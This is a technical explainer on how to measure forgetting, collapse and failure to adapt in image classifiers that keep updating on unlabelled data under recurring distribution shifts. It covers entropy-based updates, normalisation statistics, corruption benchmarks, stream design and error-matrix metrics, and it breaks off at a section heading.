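# Measuring forgetting and instability in models that adapt to recurring distribution shifts

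## How models adapt during use, and why conditions return

Test-time adaptation is a family of machine-learning methods that keep updating a trained model on unlabelled data while the model is in use. These methods are needed because a model usually works best on data that resemble its training data, and the data it receives in use often stop resembling them, for example when dust settles on a camera lens or the sun goes down.

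An image classifier attached to a fixed camera above a road junction sorts each frame by what it shows, such as a car, truck or cyclist. Engineers trained the classifier on clear daytime photographs, but the camera also films at night, in rain and in fog. Each condition returns many times because the camera never moves and the weather repeats. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2023) uses a surveillance camera of this kind as its example. If the classifier keeps changing during use, it may not handle the thirtieth foggy morning as well as the first, so the first week of operation cannot show whether early success will last.

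The source model is the trained model before any adaptation, and testers run it frozen as the baseline. A domain is one condition of the input data, such as fog. A visit is one uninterrupted period in which the data stream stays in one domain. If fog lifts at ten and comes back at six, that counts as two visits to fog. A cycle is one run through the whole list of domains. Test designers create these cycles, and real weather does not follow them.

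Distribution shift is a mismatch between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several kinds and covers only covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relation between input and correct label stays the same. For example, a truck looks different in fog but should still be labeled a truck. In label shift, the mix of classes changes, as when a medical model is moved to a region where the disease is more common. Both shifts can easily affect a street camera at night, when images are darker and fewer cyclists ride.

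### One update step

Why not collect labelled fog pictures and retrain? Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, point out that when a model first meets new data nobody has had time to label them, and the model must go on producing answers. The training data may also be missing on the device, for reasons of privacy or bandwidth, or be too large to process again. That leaves the model's own weights and the incoming images. With those, one step of adaptation goes like this:

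1. A batch of images arrives, say 64 frames, without labels.
2. The model computes a probability for every class on every image. The class with the highest probability is its prediction.
3. A loss function turns these probabilities into a single number. No label enters the calculation.
4. Gradient descent changes some of the weights a little, in the direction that lowers the loss on this batch.
5. The next batch passes through the changed weights.

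In Tent, the model makes its predictions for a batch before its weights are updated, so an update affects only later batches. Hoang and his co-authors use the opposite order in their formal definition, where the model adapts to a batch before giving its final prediction for it. In both versions, the model cannot return to a batch once the stream has moved on.

Nothing in this loop reverses step 4. After a thousand batches, the weights have been through a thousand small changes, and the model's predictions in tonight's fog depend on all of them.

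### The entropy loss

Step 3 is the odd part. How can a loss say anything useful without labels? Tent's answer is Shannon entropy, a measure of how undecided a prediction is:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over the classes, and p is the probability of each. Lowering the entropy makes the model more confident. With two classes, car and truck, and natural logarithms, a prediction of 0.5 and 0.5 has the maximum entropy, 0.693. The entropy falls to 0.673 at 0.6 and 0.4, to 0.325 at 0.9 and 0.1, and to 0.056 at 0.99 and 0.01.

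Minimizing entropy raises the probability of whichever class is already more likely. Let p be the predicted probability of "car" and z its log-odds, log(p/(1−p)). The slope of the entropy with respect to z is −z·p(1−p). At p = 0.6, the log-odds are 0.405 and the slope is −0.097, so gradient descent raises z and "car" gains. If p were 0.4, the slope would be positive and "truck" would gain. If the frame really shows a truck and the model gives "car" 0.6, the update strengthens the mistake, and the loss falls by the same amount as it would for a correct prediction.

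Tent relies on the model being right more often than wrong when it leans towards one class. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues support this assumption with measurements on corrupted images, where predictions with lower entropy have lower error rates and heavier corruption goes with higher entropy. For a single image, entropy can be minimized trivially by giving all the probability to the leading class. Tent therefore lowers the entropy of a whole batch at once, through weights that all the images share. This only partly solves the problem, because a model that assigned every image to "car" with full certainty would also have zero entropy.

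A method closely related to the entropy loss trains the model on pseudo-labels, which are its own predictions treated as true labels in an ordinary training loss. Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, observe that if the pseudo-label is the full set of predicted probabilities, and not just the winning class, the resulting objective is Tent's entropy. Both approaches therefore share the weakness that the model can train on its own wrong predictions.

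### Batch-normalisation statistics

Tent changes less than 1% of a network's parameters, all in the normalisation layers.

Each layer of an image network computes many features, and a feature is roughly a number that is high when some pattern is present. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced a layer that puts every feature on a common scale. It subtracts the feature's mean μ, divides by its standard deviation σ, then multiplies by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β:

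y = γ · (x − μ)/σ + β

The batch-normalisation statistics are the mean and the standard deviation (or its square, the variance). During training, the layer computes them from the current batch. In ordinary use, it applies fixed values from the training data, because Ioffe and Szegedy wanted the output for an image to depend only on that image.

Stored statistics no longer fit the data when the domain changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature has mean 10 and standard deviation 2 in clear weather, but mean 6 and standard deviation 1 in fog. A value of 7 in a foggy frame is above average for fog, but the stored statistics normalize it to (7 − 10)/2 = −1.5, well below average, and every later layer works from that result. Fog's own statistics would normalize it to +1. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues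 (2020) proposed estimating the statistics on the corrupted images and leaving the weights unchanged. Tent also re-estimates the statistics, then adjusts γ and β by gradient descent.

There is a price, which is that an image's prediction now depends on its neighbours in the batch. Small batches give noisy statistics. For a feature measured once per image, the mean of 64 independent images is typically off by an eighth of a standard deviation, and the mean of 4 images by a half. (Real features have many positions per image, which helps somewhat.) Schneider and colleagues soften the problem by blending the stored source mean with the test mean:

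μ = N/(N+n) · μ_source + n/(N+n) · μ_test

Here n is the number of test images, and N is the number of images the source mean counts as in the weighted average. With N = 16, the source mean gets 80% of the weight for a batch of 4 images and 20% for a batch of 64. The same weighting applies to the variance.

Batches dominated by one class cause a different problem, which more images of the same class won't fix. *NOTE* (Gong, Jeong and colleagues, 2022) describes a self-driving car that passes mostly cars on the highway and then meets pedestrians and bicycles downtown. Its images form a correlated stream, in which neighbouring samples tend to share a class. In the junction example, suppose a feature is 8 for trucks and 2 for everything else. In a batch that is half trucks, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 3, so trucks are normalized to +1 and the rest to −1. If a convoy of trucks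 fills the whole batch, the mean is 8 and every truck is normalized to 0, which removes the difference that identified them. *NOTE* adds that the uneven mix of classes also biases the entropy loss, which skews the weight updates.

Batches that mix conditions also cause trouble. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, note that each distribution ideally has its own statistics, but a batch that is half fog and half sunshine produces one compromise set for both. They favour group normalisation and layer normalisation, which compute statistics within a single image, so the other images in the batch don't affect them.

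When conditions recur, the most important distinction is between adaptation that persists across batches and adaptation that does not. A model that adapts only by recomputing statistics on each batch keeps nothing from earlier batches, so it handles the tenth visit to fog just as it handled the first, given the same images. Damage can carry over from one visit to the next only through what persists, which includes changes to γ, β or any other weight and statistics kept as a running average, as in Gong and colleagues' method.

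### Teacher and student

If the model's own predictions are unreliable targets, a steadier source of targets might help. Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, developed one for training with few labels. It is a second copy of the network whose weights are a running average of the first copy's. Wang, Fink and colleagues applied the idea to test-time adaptation in a method called CoTTA.

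Both copies start as the source model. For each batch the teacher, which is the averaged copy, produces pseudo-labels. The student takes a gradient step that brings its predictions closer to them. Then the teacher moves a very short way towards the student:

new teacher = 0.999 × old teacher + 0.001 × new student

The old teacher's share is usually 0.999. The CoTTA paper calls this share α, while Hoang's paper uses α for the new student's share. CoTTA uses the teacher's prediction as its output. A single bad batch can disrupt the student, but it shifts the teacher by only a thousandth of the difference between them.

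Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* that after n steps the source weights make up 0.999ⁿ of the averaged teacher, and past students make up the rest. The source weights' share halves about every 693 steps. At 64 images per batch, 50,000 images take about 780 steps, which leaves the source weights a share of 46%. Fifteen such stretches leave them less than one part in 100,000. The teacher may still be close to the source weights, since the students also began there and may not have moved far, but after that many batches the average no longer holds it there. Sójka and colleagues conclude that averaging delays the build-up of errors but does not prevent it.

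### The corruption datasets

Testing any of this takes labelled images in many conditions. The labels stay hidden from the model and serve only for scoring. Most of the field relies on two collections from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. ImageNet-C starts from the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, which fall into 1,000 classes, and CIFAR-10-C from the 10,000 small test images of CIFAR-10, which fall into ten. Software then damages every image in 15 ways:

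| Group | Corruption types |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each type comes in five severities, which makes 75 combinations, each counted as a domain. Many experiments use only the highest severity. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) still does so, citing earlier practice. At that severity, ImageNet-C has 750,000 images and CIFAR-10-C has 150,000.

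Every domain contains the same photographs, so a difference in accuracy between fog and snow cannot come from harder pictures. However, a real camera would not record identical scenes under every condition. An algorithm generates the fog, and no domain shows night, though Hendrycks and Dietterich relate Gaussian noise to low light and the brightness corruption to changing daylight. Results on these datasets therefore describe how models handle artificially corrupted photographs, and how far they carry over to a real junction is an open question.

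Hendrycks and Dietterich designed the datasets to test networks that had finished training, not models that adapt during use, and asked researchers not to train on the corrupted images. Schneider and colleagues objected that this underrates models in many real settings. For example, a car in a sandstorm receives many sandstorm images in a row and could use them to adapt. They asked for adapted models to be scored separately.

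### From fresh starts to a continuous stream

*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers in early experiments adapted a model to one corruption at one severity, recorded its score, and restored the source weights before the next test. This restoration is called a reset. It keeps what happened in one domain from affecting the next, but it requires someone to tell the model when the domain changes, which nobody does at the junction.

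Wang, Fink and colleagues removed the resets in 2022, creating what became the standard continual protocol. Their model starts from the source weights, goes through all 15 corruptions at severity 5, and carries its weights from each corruption into the next. On CIFAR-10-C, the sequence begins with the three kinds of noise and ends with JPEG compression. The corruptions switch abruptly, and the model receives no signal when they do. Press and colleagues object to the abrupt switches because changes such as day to night are usually gradual.

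Its measure is online error, the share of wrong predictions made while the model is adapting, with each batch scored as it arrives. Suppose a visit consists of ten batches of 100 images, and the model gets 45, 38, 33, 30, 28, 26, 25, 25, 25 and 25 of them wrong. The online error is 300 out of 1,000, or 30%, although the model had settled at 25% by the seventh batch. The online error is higher because it includes the first batches, when the weights still suit the previous domain. Including them is fair for a camera in service, since it would actually make those mistakes in use.

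A run is one complete execution of such a test, with one ordering of the domains and one random seed. The seed is a number that fixes the chance elements, such as how the software shuffles the images. On the corruption datasets, a run of the 2022 protocol is a single cycle of 15 visits, each to a different domain, so a condition such as fog appears only once.

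## Building a test stream that revisits its domains

A single cycle through the domains cannot show how a model handles fog the second time. The simplest fix is to repeat the list of domains. Wang, Fink and colleagues repeated theirs ten times in 2022, and Hoang and colleagues later built a protocol on repetition, called recurring test-time adaptation. The model goes through the same domains 20 times and carries its adapted weights from each cycle into the next, so a tester can compare its error in late cycles with its error in the first.

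On the corruption datasets, their stream contains all 15 corruption types at severity 5. The ordering is the same in every cycle, starting with motion blur, snow and fog and ending with pixelation, JPEG compression and impulse noise. The stream is correlated, and the software generates it once, so every method receives the same one. (What Hoang and colleagues number as visits 1 to 20 are cycles in the terms used here, since each figure averages over all the domains.)

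The design is deliberately simple. Returning to a known condition is about the easiest change for a model to handle, so a method that gets worse on this stream will probably get worse on a harder one. Passing the test proves less, because a stream's settings can hide a decline or produce one.

### Which domains return

The 15 corruptions vary widely in difficulty. At severity 5, the frozen vision transformer in *Not Every Correction Helps* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) correctly classifies 63.8% of JPEG-compressed images but only 8.6% of images with damaged contrast. Error therefore varies along the stream even if the model never changes. Press and colleagues add that the uneven difficulty makes results fluctuate between runs. Comparing fog only with earlier fog keeps differences in difficulty between domains out of the comparison, but an adapting model still makes more wrong pseudo-labels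 in a hard domain and carries the resulting updates into the next one.

One answer is to pick domains of similar difficulty. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) keeps only the four ImageNet-C corruptions on which its source model is less than 10% accurate. Its stream cycles through Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise and contrast 20 times in that order, with 5,000 images per corruption in each cycle, for a total of 400,000 images.

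However, three of those four domains are noise. Adapting to shot noise probably also helps a model maintain its performance on Gaussian noise, so only the contrast domain interrupts this reinforcement. The stream tests a model over a long period of adaptation, but it is a weak test of whether the model can still handle a domain it has not seen for a while. Lim and colleagues describe the stream as easy to adapt to. They also built a companion stream from clip art, infographics, paintings and sketches in 109 classes, and Hoang's group included a dataset of clip art, paintings and sketches. These streams extend the evidence beyond photographs corrupted by software, though a road camera would not encounter such shifts.

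Choosing only hard domains leaves out the mild ones, where adaptation can do harm. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested three methods on all 75 domains of CIFAR-10-C, starting from the source weights for each domain. Every method did worse than the frozen source model on six or seven domains, all of them low-severity cases of brightness, fog, contrast and defocus blur where the source model was already at least 90% accurate. A stream that stays at severity 5 contains none of these cases. The weather at the junction is probably decent most of the time, so a stream meant to resemble the camera's conditions should include mild severities and undamaged photographs.

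### How long a visit lasts, and how many cycles follow

If each visit has 5,000 images, 15 corruptions make 75,000 images per cycle, and 20 cycles make 1.5 million. In batches of 64, the model updates about 78 times per visit, 1,170 times per cycle and 23,400 times over the run. Hoang and colleagues describe another stream, of 5.1 million images, as significantly longer than their 20 cycles. This is consistent with visits of 5,000 images, but the visits could not be the full 50,000 images per corruption in ImageNet-C, because 20 cycles would then total 15 million.

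Visit length affects the score directly, because online error includes the adjustment period after each change. Take again the model that gets 45, 38, 33, 30, 28, 26 and then a steady 25 images wrong per batch of 100. Its online error depends heavily on when the visit ends:

| Batches in the visit | Wrong predictions | Online error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 116 of 300 | 38.7% |
| 10 | 300 of 1,000 | 30.0% |
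| 100 | 2,550 of 10,000 | 25.5% |

The model is the same in every row, so scores from streams with different visit lengths are not comparable, even on identical domains. Batch size also matters, because 5,000 images give 78 updates in batches of 64 but only 25 in batches of 200. A useful description of a stream includes the number of images and updates per visit.

The gap before a domain returns is just as important, because it determines how much the model adapts to other conditions between visits. With 15 domains of 5,000 images each, 70,000 other images separate two visits to fog. In the four-corruption stream, the gap is 15,000 images.

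Guha Majumdar and Saha also ran a stream without resets, which shows how little recurrence a cyclic design can contain. They cycled through Gaussian noise, motion blur, fog, contrast, JPEG compression and snow at severity 5, with 32 batches of each. A full cycle takes 192 batches, but the stream stops after 256, so only Gaussian noise and motion blur return, once each, after 160 batches of other corruptions.

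| Stream | Domains | One visit | Cycles | Total length | Gap before a return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoang and colleagues, at 5,000 images per visit | 15 | 5,000 images | 20 | 1,500,000 images | 70,000 images |
| Lim and colleagues | 4 | 5,000 images | 20 | 400,000 images | 15,000 images |
| Guha Majumdar and Saha | 6 | 32 batches | 1⅓ | 256 batches | 160 batches |

None of the three methods collapsed on the 256-batch stream, but the reported finding is limited to that length and schedule. 256 batches are only about a hundredth of the 23,400 worked out above. Two visits can reveal a sudden loss, but they provide almost no evidence about a slow one, which might be a fraction of a point per cycle.

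Hoang and colleagues chose 20 cycles because the methods they tested had fully shown their decline by then. For TRIBE, a strong method, they needed 40 cycles before the risk of collapse became clear on CIFAR-10-C, so a flat curve over 20 cycles doesn't show that a method will remain stable over more.

More cycles also introduce a confound. By the fifteenth cycle, the model has returned to fog 14 times, but it has also made more than 16,000 updates. If its error has risen, the cause may be the switching back and forth or the number of updates. Repeating the domains cannot separate these explanations, but a tester could compare the error with that on an equally long stream that stays in one domain.

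If every visit has the same length, a method that resets itself after a fixed number of batches may happen to suit the schedule or clash with it. Lim and colleagues therefore also drew the durations at random, choosing 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 batches for each corruption in one variant. Random durations are closer to how weather changes, but two visits to fog may now differ in length, so part of any difference in their online error comes from the adjustment period.

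### Abrupt or gradual change

In the formal definition of the recurring protocol, the data follow one distribution for a whole visit and then switch abruptly to the next, for example from heavy snow in one batch to heavy fog in the following batch. Because the changes are abrupt, a tester knows exactly where each visit begins and can measure how fast the model recovers. However, abrupt changes are unrealistic, and errors made just after a switch may contribute to the model's later decline.

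Zhang's group ran four kinds of stream on ImageNet-C: abrupt changes, returning corruptions with irregular durations, interleaved corruptions, and ten repeated cycles. When corruptions are interleaved, a batch can hold several domains at once, so the stream has no separate visits to each domain. It can be used to test whether a method copes with mixtures, but not what happens when a domain returns.

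Press and colleagues built a gradual alternative, Continually Changing Corruptions, or CCC. It damages each photograph twice, with two different corruptions from ImageNet-C, and slowly exchanges one for the other. The construction works as follows:

1. The software divides the severity scale more finely, from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25. This gives 21 levels for each corruption.
2. The researchers measure how hard every combination is. They apply each one to 5,000 ImageNet photographs and record the accuracy of a frozen ResNet-50, a standard image network.
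3. They choose a target accuracy for the frozen model: 34% for CCC-Easy, 17% for CCC-Medium or 2% for CCC-Hard.
4. The stream starts with one corruption, at the severity that comes closest to the target.
5. At each step, the software either weakens the old corruption by 0.25 or strengthens the new one by 0.25, whichever keeps the measured accuracy nearer to the target.
6. Each step supplies 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 images. When the old corruption has gone, the next exchange begins.

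The measurement in step 2 covers 15 × 14 ordered pairs of corruptions, each at 21 × 21 pairs of severities, for a total of 92,610 combinations. At 5,000 images per combination, that is about 463 million images, in line with the total Press and colleagues report.

Changing from motion blur at severity 3 to Gaussian noise at severity 3 takes 12 steps to weaken the blur and 12 to strengthen the noise. At 2,000 images per step, that is 48,000 images, close to the 50,000 that ImageNet-C has for each corruption. A full run has 7.5 million images, ten times as many as one cycle of ImageNet-C at severity 5. Combining three difficulties, three speeds and three orderings gives 27 runs.

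CCC holds difficulty nearly constant, so a lasting fall in accuracy suggests that the model has degraded rather than that the data has become harder. CCC is also long enough to reveal slow failures. ETA, a method that updates only on images selected as reliable and informative, looked stable over one cycle of ImageNet-C but ended up less accurate than the source model on CCC.

CCC doesn't provide matched visits to the same domain. Corruption types do recur, because a run has room for about 150 exchanges of the length just described and there are only 15 types. Lim and colleagues count this repetition among the causes of collapse on CCC. But fog may appear mixed with noise and later return mixed with blur at a different severity, so there is no clean pair of visits to compare. CCC is suited to testing whether a model keeps working over a long run, but a cyclic stream is better for testing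 whether it still handles fog as well as it once did.

Hoang and colleagues tested their own method and two others on both kinds of stream and reached similar conclusions about the methods on each. They take this as support for the simpler, cyclic design. The agreement is reassuring, but three methods are a small sample.

### Mixed or correlated classes

The recurring protocol makes its correlated stream with a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random shares that add up to 100%. The stream can be pictured as a series of short stretches, each with its own randomly drawn share of images from each class. When the parameter *a* is large, all classes get nearly the same share, but when it is small, one or two classes make up almost all the images in a stretch.

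A short formula makes this concrete. With K classes, the chance that two images from the same stretch share a class is on average

(a + 1) / (K·a + 1)

For ten classes and *a* = 0.1, the value Hoang and colleagues use on CIFAR-10-C, this gives 1.1/2, or 55%. With evenly mixed classes it would be 10%. On CIFAR-100-C, which has 100 classes, they use 0.01, and the formula gives about 50%. (Real streams must also use up a balanced set of images over the whole visit, so their exact shares differ somewhat.)

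Correlated classes make the test harder and more realistic, since real cameras do see runs of one class, such as convoys, but they also add a second cause of failure. When Wang, Fink and colleagues repeated their domains ten times with mixed classes, their method CoTTA seemed to hold up. On the correlated CIFAR-10-C stream, its error exceeded the source model's in the first cycle, before any domain had returned, so recurrence cannot explain that failure. Running the same schedule of domains twice, once with correlated classes and once with the images shuffled within each visit, separates the two causes.

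Lim and colleagues made this comparison for a single cycle of ImageNet-C. With *a* = 0.1, every method they tested scored within 0.7 percentage points of its result on mixed classes. Hoang and colleagues used the same value on ImageNet-C, and CoTTA misclassified almost everything in the first cycle. The two set-ups also differ in other ways, so the contrast has no single explanation, but it suggests that *a* alone describes a stream poorly. For 1,000 classes, the formula above gives only about 1% at 0.1, and the result also depends on how the software turns the shares into an order of images. Testers could report how many different classes an average batch contains.

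### The same pictures or new ones

A test stream usually reuses the same photographs each time a corruption such as fog returns, whereas a real camera at a road junction would film different cars. If a run uses all 10,000 photographs of CIFAR-10-C for 15 corruptions and 20 cycles, the model adapts to each photograph 300 times.

Reusing the same pictures in every cycle can make a method look better or worse than it is. Error may fall over the cycles because the model has seen those pictures before, not because it handles fog better. Each update tends to strengthen the answer the model already favours, so if it gets a picture right, it starts the next showing with more confidence in the right answer. If it gets the picture wrong, each showing may entrench the mistake, and error may rise in a way it would not with new pictures.

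Its size probably depends on how much of the network a method changes. Lim and colleagues report that ETA adjusts about 53,000 of the 25.5 million parameters in a ResNet-50, while Zhang and colleagues list 86 million for CoTTA in their vision transformer. A method that can change every weight can store far more details specific to single images.

The 256-batch study very likely replayed the same images when it revisited a corruption. One of its methods only recomputes normalisation statistics on each batch and keeps nothing between batches. That method's accuracy was 72.46% on both visits to Gaussian noise and 85.94% on both visits to motion blur, and two different samples of images would rarely agree to a hundredth of a point on both corruptions. Tent gained two points on its second visit to Gaussian noise. The gain may come from useful learning or from familiarity with those particular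 images, and this design cannot separate the two.

CCC reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Press and colleagues say that their process can generate very long datasets without reusing images. But it draws from the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, so a run of 7.5 million images must use each photograph about 150 times on average. Because the photographs are randomly cropped and flipped, the model rarely gets exactly the same input twice, but it still sees the same objects repeatedly.

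CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C have too few photographs to supply a large set of new ones for every visit. In a stream of 15 corruptions and 20 cycles, never repeating a photograph leaves 33 images per visit on CIFAR-10-C and 166 on ImageNet-C. If a photograph may appear under all 15 corruptions within one cycle but never in a later cycle, each visit can have 500 images on CIFAR-10-C and 2,500 on ImageNet-C. Using new images also makes some visits harder than others by chance. With 500 images and an error rate near 25%, the standard error is about 1.9 percentage points, which could hide a slow decline. Scoring the frozen source model on the same images would help show which visits happened to be hard.

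A better control is to hold some photographs out of the stream under every corruption. On CIFAR-10-C, the tester could use 8,000 photographs in the stream and hold out the other 2,000. The split must be by photograph, because otherwise the model could adapt to a snowy version of a truck photograph and later be tested on the foggy version. At the end of each visit to fog, the tester copies the model, turns off all updates in the copy and scores it on foggy versions of the 2,000 held-out photographs. The tester then discards the copy, so these photographs never affect the model that continues through the stream.

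Suppose a frozen copy of the model, scored at the end of the first visit, gets 25% wrong on both the stream's photographs and the held-out ones. If a copy from the tenth visit gets 20% wrong on the stream's photographs and 24% wrong on the held-out ones, four of the five points gained are specific to familiar pictures. If both errors had fallen to 20%, the model would have learned something about fog in general. Both sets need to be scored with frozen copies because online error also includes the adjustment period and would not be comparable.

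The published results on repeated domains lack such a control. Hoang and colleagues, Lim and colleagues, and Guha Majumdar and Saha all score the model on the images it is adapting to. Hoang and colleagues do use separate evaluation data in a simulation with two artificial clusters of numbers, where they adapt the classifier to 6,000 samples and measure its errors on another 2,000. Doing the same with images would take little extra computation. For 15 corruptions and 20 cycles, 2,000 held-out photographs would add 600,000 predictions and no weight updates.

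Held-out photographs also let the tester measure error at any point in the stream. For example, a copy of the model can be tested on foggy pictures at the last batch of snow before fog returns. Online error can't provide this measurement because it covers fog only while the model is already adapting to it.

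## Telling forgetting apart from collapse and from failure to adapt

Suppose a model gets 45% of foggy frames wrong on its tenth visit to fog. It may have handled fog well earlier and then lost that ability, which is forgetting. It may have collapsed, so that it now fails in clear weather too. Or it may never have done any better in fog, which is a failure to adapt. To tell which happened, a tester has to compare the 45% with the model's error rates on earlier visits to fog and in clear weather.

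### The error matrix

The scores from a recurring stream fit into an error matrix, with one row for each domain and one column for each cycle. Let E(d, k) be the model's error on domain d in cycle k, and S(d) the source model's error on the same images. Three differences are useful:

- Change since the first visit: E(d, k) − E(d, 1)
- Change since the best earlier visit: E(d, k) − the lowest of E(d, 1), …, E(d, k−1)
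- Gap to the source model: E(d, k) − S(d)

A positive number means the model is now worse than whatever the tester compares it with.

The first two come from continual learning, a field in which researchers train one model on a series of labelled tasks. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, tested their model on every task each time it finished one. They recorded R(i, j), the accuracy on task j after training on task i. With T tasks, their measure of backward transfer is

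BWT = 1/(T−1) · Σ [R(T, i) − R(i, i)], summed over i = 1, …, T−1

Each term compares the final accuracy on a task with the accuracy just after the model learned it. A negative result means later training lowered accuracy on earlier tasks, and a large negative result is called catastrophic forgetting.

Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, replaced the starting point with the best accuracy so far. Writing a(l, j) for the accuracy on task j after task l, they define the forgetting of task j after task k as

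f = max a(l, j) − a(k, j), with the maximum over l = 1, …, k−1

In the paper's example, accuracy on the first of four tasks goes 0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5. Backward transfer measures the loss from the initial 0.7 and gives 0.2, while the new formula measures it from the peak of 0.8 and gives 0.3. The change since the best earlier visit is the same formula, written with errors instead of accuracies.

RoTTA is a teacher-student method that also keeps a small, class-balanced memory of recent images. Hoang and colleagues ran it on their correlated ImageNet-C stream. Its average error over the 15 corruptions was 68.3% in the first cycle, 61.8% in its best cycle, and 99.6% in the twentieth, a rise of 31.3 points from the first cycle or 37.8 from the best. The table also includes their figures for CoTTA and for ROID, a method that keeps mixing some of the source weights back into the model.

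| Method, dataset and cycle | Error | Since first cycle | Since best earlier cycle | Gap to source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoTTA, ImageNet-C, cycle 5 | 68.4% | +0.1 | +6.6 | −13.6 |
| RoTTA, ImageNet-C, cycle 20 | 99.6% | +31.3 | +37.8 | +17.6 |
| CoTTA, ImageNet-C, cycle 20 | 99.7% | +1.1 | +1.1 | +17.7 |
| ROID, CIFAR-10-C, cycle 20 | 72.7% | 0.0 | +0.3 | +29.2 |

In cycle 5, RoTTA has already lost 6.6 points and is on its way to total failure, although it looks unchanged since the start and still beats the source model by a wide margin. By cycle 20, RoTTA and CoTTA have almost the same gap to the source model, but RoTTA worked for several cycles before it failed. CoTTA was already at 98.6% error in the first cycle, so its error could hardly rise further. Reporting only forgetting would therefore make CoTTA look far more stable than RoTTA.

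Comparing with the best earlier visit can overstate forgetting, because the best score is partly due to luck. If scores vary by chance, the lowest of 19 earlier errors is typically about 1.8 standard deviations below their average. With 500 new images per visit and an error rate of 25%, one standard deviation is about 1.9 points, so a model that never changed would seem to have forgotten about 3.6 points by cycle 20. ROID's 0.3 points are probably noise of this sort. Applying the same formula to the frozen source model's scores shows how much apparent forgetting chance produces. Chaudhry and colleagues mention that the average of the earlier accuracies could replace the maximum, which would reduce the problem but also hide a brief peak.

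### What an average over domains can hide

The RoTTA figures above are averages over 15 corruptions, and a loss in one domain can cancel a gain in another. *ReservoirTTA* (2025) gives an example from driving scenes in four kinds of weather, where the model assigns a class to every pixel. The score is mean intersection over union, which is the area where prediction and truth overlap divided by the area that either covers, calculated for each class and then averaged. Higher is better, so losses are negative in this table for BECoTTA, a method that adapts small sets of extra weights for different domains.

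| Weather | Visit 1 | Visit 4 | Visit 7 | Visit 10 | Since first | Since best earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 72.0 | 72.3 | 72.7 | 72.5 | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| Night | 41.2 | 41.4 | 40.7 | 40.8 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Rain | 63.4 | 64.0 | 64.6 | 64.8 | +1.4 | +0.2 |
| Snow | 60.3 | 61.3 | 61.0 | 60.3 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Average of the scores | 59.2 | 59.8 | 59.8 | 59.6 | +0.4 | −0.15 |

On average, the method improves by 0.4 points between visits 1 and 10. Rain accounts for most of the gain, while performance at night gets worse. Snow loses a full point between visits 4 and 10, which returns it to its visit 1 level. These differences are small and could be noise, but the average would hide losses in the same way if they were all ten times as large.

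The measured forgetting also depends on whether scores are averaged before or after it is calculated. The average score fell by 0.15 points from its best value, but the changes for the four kinds of weather in the last column, three losses and one gain, average −0.4. The figures differ because the best earlier visit was visit 7 for fog and rain, but visit 4 for night and snow. Forgetting calculated from cycle averages can therefore never exceed the average of the forgetting in each domain, so RoTTA's 37.8 points are a minimum, and a full matrix of 15 rows might give more.

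An average can also hide a domain where adaptation makes the model worse. At visit 10 of the same experiment, a reduced version of CoTTA averaged 58.6, against 56.7 for the frozen source model, but at night it scored 39.9, slightly below the source model's 40.3.

### Why online error understates forgetting

A complete matrix can still hide forgetting if its entries are online errors, because the model relearns the domain while the tester scores it. Suppose a model has settled at 25% error in fog, forgets much of what it learned there during the other conditions, and gets 60% wrong in the first batch when fog returns. Its error then falls to 45%, 35% and 28% in the next three batches and stays at 25% from then on. These four batches add 35 + 20 + 10 + 3 = 68 percentage points of error compared with those of a model that forgot nothing. Averaged over a visit of 78 batches, that is 0.9 points,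 so the online error is 25.9% instead of 25.0%. If the visit had only 10 batches, the same forgetting would add 6.8 points.

If the model forgets and relearns by the same amount on every visit, the change between visits is zero and the matrix row for fog is flat. Even if the model lost everything it had learned between visits, its online error would be as steady as that of a model that lost nothing.

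Something like this happens in practice with EATA, a version of ETA that also penalises changes to weights that mattered for the source data. In the recurring stream of *ReservoirTTA*, EATA's average error on ImageNet-C fell slightly, from 57.5% in the first cycle to 55.9% in the twentieth, but a close-up of the snow corruption over 20 visits shows a spike in error when snow returns. Errors in those first batches matter for a road camera because drivers may be least prepared in the first minutes of a snowfall.

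One remedy is to score the first few batches after each return separately. Three figures are enough to measure how much the model kept: its error when fog first appears, its error at the end of that foggy period, and its error when fog returns. If these are 45%, 25% and 40%, the model's error fell by 20 points during the first foggy period and had risen by 15 when fog returned, so the model lost three quarters of its improvement. The first figure is needed because a spike in error on return does not by itself prove complete forgetting. If the error on return were 30%, the model would still have got worse since the end of the first foggy period, but it would have kept most of its improvement.

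The first batches are a small sample, however. Three batches of 64 contain 192 images, and at an error rate of 40% the standard error is about 3.5 points. Averaging over 15 domains reduces it to roughly 0.9 points but hides which domain got worse. In a correlated stream, those batches may also contain only a few classes, so the score partly depends on which classes come first. Some methods update on a batch before making predictions for it. For these methods, the tester should also record the predictions of the weights from before the update, or the score will already include one step of relearning.

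### Frozen copies, tested on every domain

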